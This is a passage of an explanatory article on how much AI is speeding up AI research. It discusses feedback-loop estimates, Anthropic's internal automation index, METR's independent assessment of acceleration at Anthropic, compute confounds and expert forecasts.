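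Averaging over 16 points has the opposite effect, because it hides any recent rise. Suppose the first eight points made staff only 30 per cent more productive and the rest of the fourfold gain came from the last eight. Each of the later points would then raise productivity by 14 per cent, and the loop's current strength would be 0.91. Cunningham and his coauthors think e probably is rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

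They also describe a way to estimate e that doesn't rely on people's reports of their own productivity. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on an input equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. An extra index point is equivalent to roughly 16 to 35 per cent more AI workers. With r at 1, even at the top of that range, running AI workers would have to take up about half of all research spending for the loop to reach the threshold. At the bottom of the range, even the entire budget would not quite be enough.

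No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and his coauthors think it is still low. It may be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Such rapid growth also makes the estimate of r less certain. Suppose AI workers account for a tenth of research spending and their compute grows 100-fold in half a year. Research effort would then be growing almost sevenfold a year instead of threefold. Unless algorithmic progress had also sped up, r would be below 0.6.

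Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how more capable models affect algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for establishing that the loop is at 0.56.

### What the automation figures count

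AI companies publish much more about how much work AI does than about how much it speeds up research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

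Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase in code still implies that coding agents have at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his model and conclusion. The result also depends on how much extra code increases research output. If 1 per cent more code raised a researcher's output by a third of a per cent, eight times as much code would double it, but at a fifth of a per cent the gain would be only 1.5-fold.

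IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built its research automation index, which covers more than coding. The company collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026, and grouped them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's contribution on a six-level scale proposed by Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

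By August 2026, Claude led, in this sense, about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it without human involvement. Claude models both gathered the evidence and rated it, so a bias in their judgement could affect the whole index.

The index also doesn't measure the pace of research. If Claude's 26 per cent of the work had previously taken 26 per cent of staff time and now took none, the same staff could complete about 35 per cent more projects. The actual gain could be smaller if people spend a lot of time checking Claude's work, or larger if AI also speeds up the tasks that people still lead.

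### Tests of AI as a researcher

Tests of research ability have mixed results. According to Cunningham and his coauthors, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. All these results come from the models' developers.

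Researchers outside the companies have tested other parts of the process. Chenglei Si and colleagues found that AI-generated research ideas received higher ratings than ideas from people. Highly rated ideas can still fail, however. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing what to do and in carrying it out. Chan and his coauthors describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference.

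An AI agent's early success may also be a poor guide to its later progress. Cunningham and his coauthors note that agents working alone on an algorithm often reach diminishing returns quickly. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare this to picking apples, where an agent can soon gather all the fruit within its reach, but more time doesn't help it get to higher branches.

These tests indicate which tasks AI can do, but the feedback loop depends on how much faster research goes when AI improves. A company could measure this with a randomised trial, giving some of its teams a new model a few months before the others.

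### Three changes that are easy to confuse

AI can do more of the research work without speeding up progress. Even if progress does speed up, it may then continue at the new rate instead of accelerating further. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, and AI's role grows after the first year. The table shows the points gained each year under three possible outcomes.

| Year | AI does more work, but progress is no faster | One-time speed-up | Rising growth rate |
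|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 60 |

The second column could describe a company where AI writes nearly all the code but a shortage of chips for experiments limits the pace of progress. In the third column, the pace doubles once. The ECI is a logarithmic scale, so capability in the sense used here grows exponentially in both columns, but faster in the third. The growth rate keeps rising only in the last column, and nobody could distinguish that from a one-time speed-up until the third year.

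A loop below the threshold can produce the one-time speed-up. At a strength of 0.56, each gain leads to a smaller one, and together they eventually make progress 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would be without feedback. Progress stays at that pace while staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, and slows if that growth stops.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether progress has sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

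METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

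Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, which would exaggerate the recent improvement. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

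The result also depends on models the public cannot test. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change in pace. Including the newest internal models makes that reading harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these models finished training between July and October 2026. That is little evidence on whether the pace has doubled once or is still rising.

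METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80 per cent figure is right, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. A loop with a strength of about 0.4 would eventually produce the same speed-up, so METR's estimate is consistent with a loop below the threshold. The strength could be higher than 0.4 if the effect is still building up, or lower if METR has overestimated AI's contribution.

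The staff's estimates are much higher. In informal polls, people using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain that staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the calibration by Cunningham and his coauthors, a 12-fold gain over 16 index points would just reach the threshold. But METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. Anthropic's progress has only about doubled, so either the staff overestimate the benefit or much of it never reaches the company's overall research.

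METR saw no evidence that shortages of data or compute, or limits on algorithmic progress, would stop further advances in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), responded that the redactions protect commercial secrets and avoid giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

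Anthropic had earlier found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version of the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

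### When more compute looks like feedback

Companies can also make a capability index such as the ECI rise faster by buying more chips. By Cunningham and his coauthors' figures, doubling either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together add about 17 points a year. If a company instead increased its training compute twentyfold in one year while algorithmic efficiency still tripled, the index would rise by about 27 points with no help from AI researchers.

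METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. This is plausible, since training compute would have to grow about 60-fold a year to double the index's pace on its own. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate and Anthropic's index behaves like the ECI, everything else that improves the models must have advanced about three times as fast as before. AI's help could explain that, but so could extra staff or more chips for experiments.

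Moving compute from one stage of training to another could also cause a temporary speed-up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by receiving rewards for successful attempts. While reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent of training compute, a company can expand it tenfold and raise the total by just 9 per cent. Once it uses half, another tenfold expansion requires more than five times as much compute in total.

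In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball pointed out that AI companies would be opening much larger data centres just as they began to deploy automated researchers. Partly for that reason, he expected 2026 to bring faster progress than any earlier year. He thought automation might raise the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by a fifth or double it, but was unlikely to increase it tenfold. When larger data centres and automated researchers arrive together, we can't tell from a faster-rising index how much each contributed.

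Some algorithmic progress may itself depend on growing compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and his coauthors describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they outgrow the available compute. In that case, capability would rise quickly while companies kept buying chips, and an observer might credit the algorithms. If the purchases stopped, progress would soon stop too, however many AI researchers worked on better algorithms. A more hopeful explanation for Gundlach's result is that researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected to have the compute for them.

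### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Chan, Clark and their coauthors cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

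Clark's forecast and the extrapolations concern what AI will be able to do, whereas METR's participants were predicting the pace of progress. Someone could expect AI to build its own successor by 2028 and still doubt that progress will triple in speed, because of diminishing returns or a shortage of compute. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's automation data to near-complete automation by the end of 2027. But the data on the share of work that Claude leads cover only about six months, and the last few tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

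At least one forecast of the pace of progress now looks too low. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold in 2026. The lowest speed-up that METR says would not surprise it is about 1.3-fold, the top of his range.
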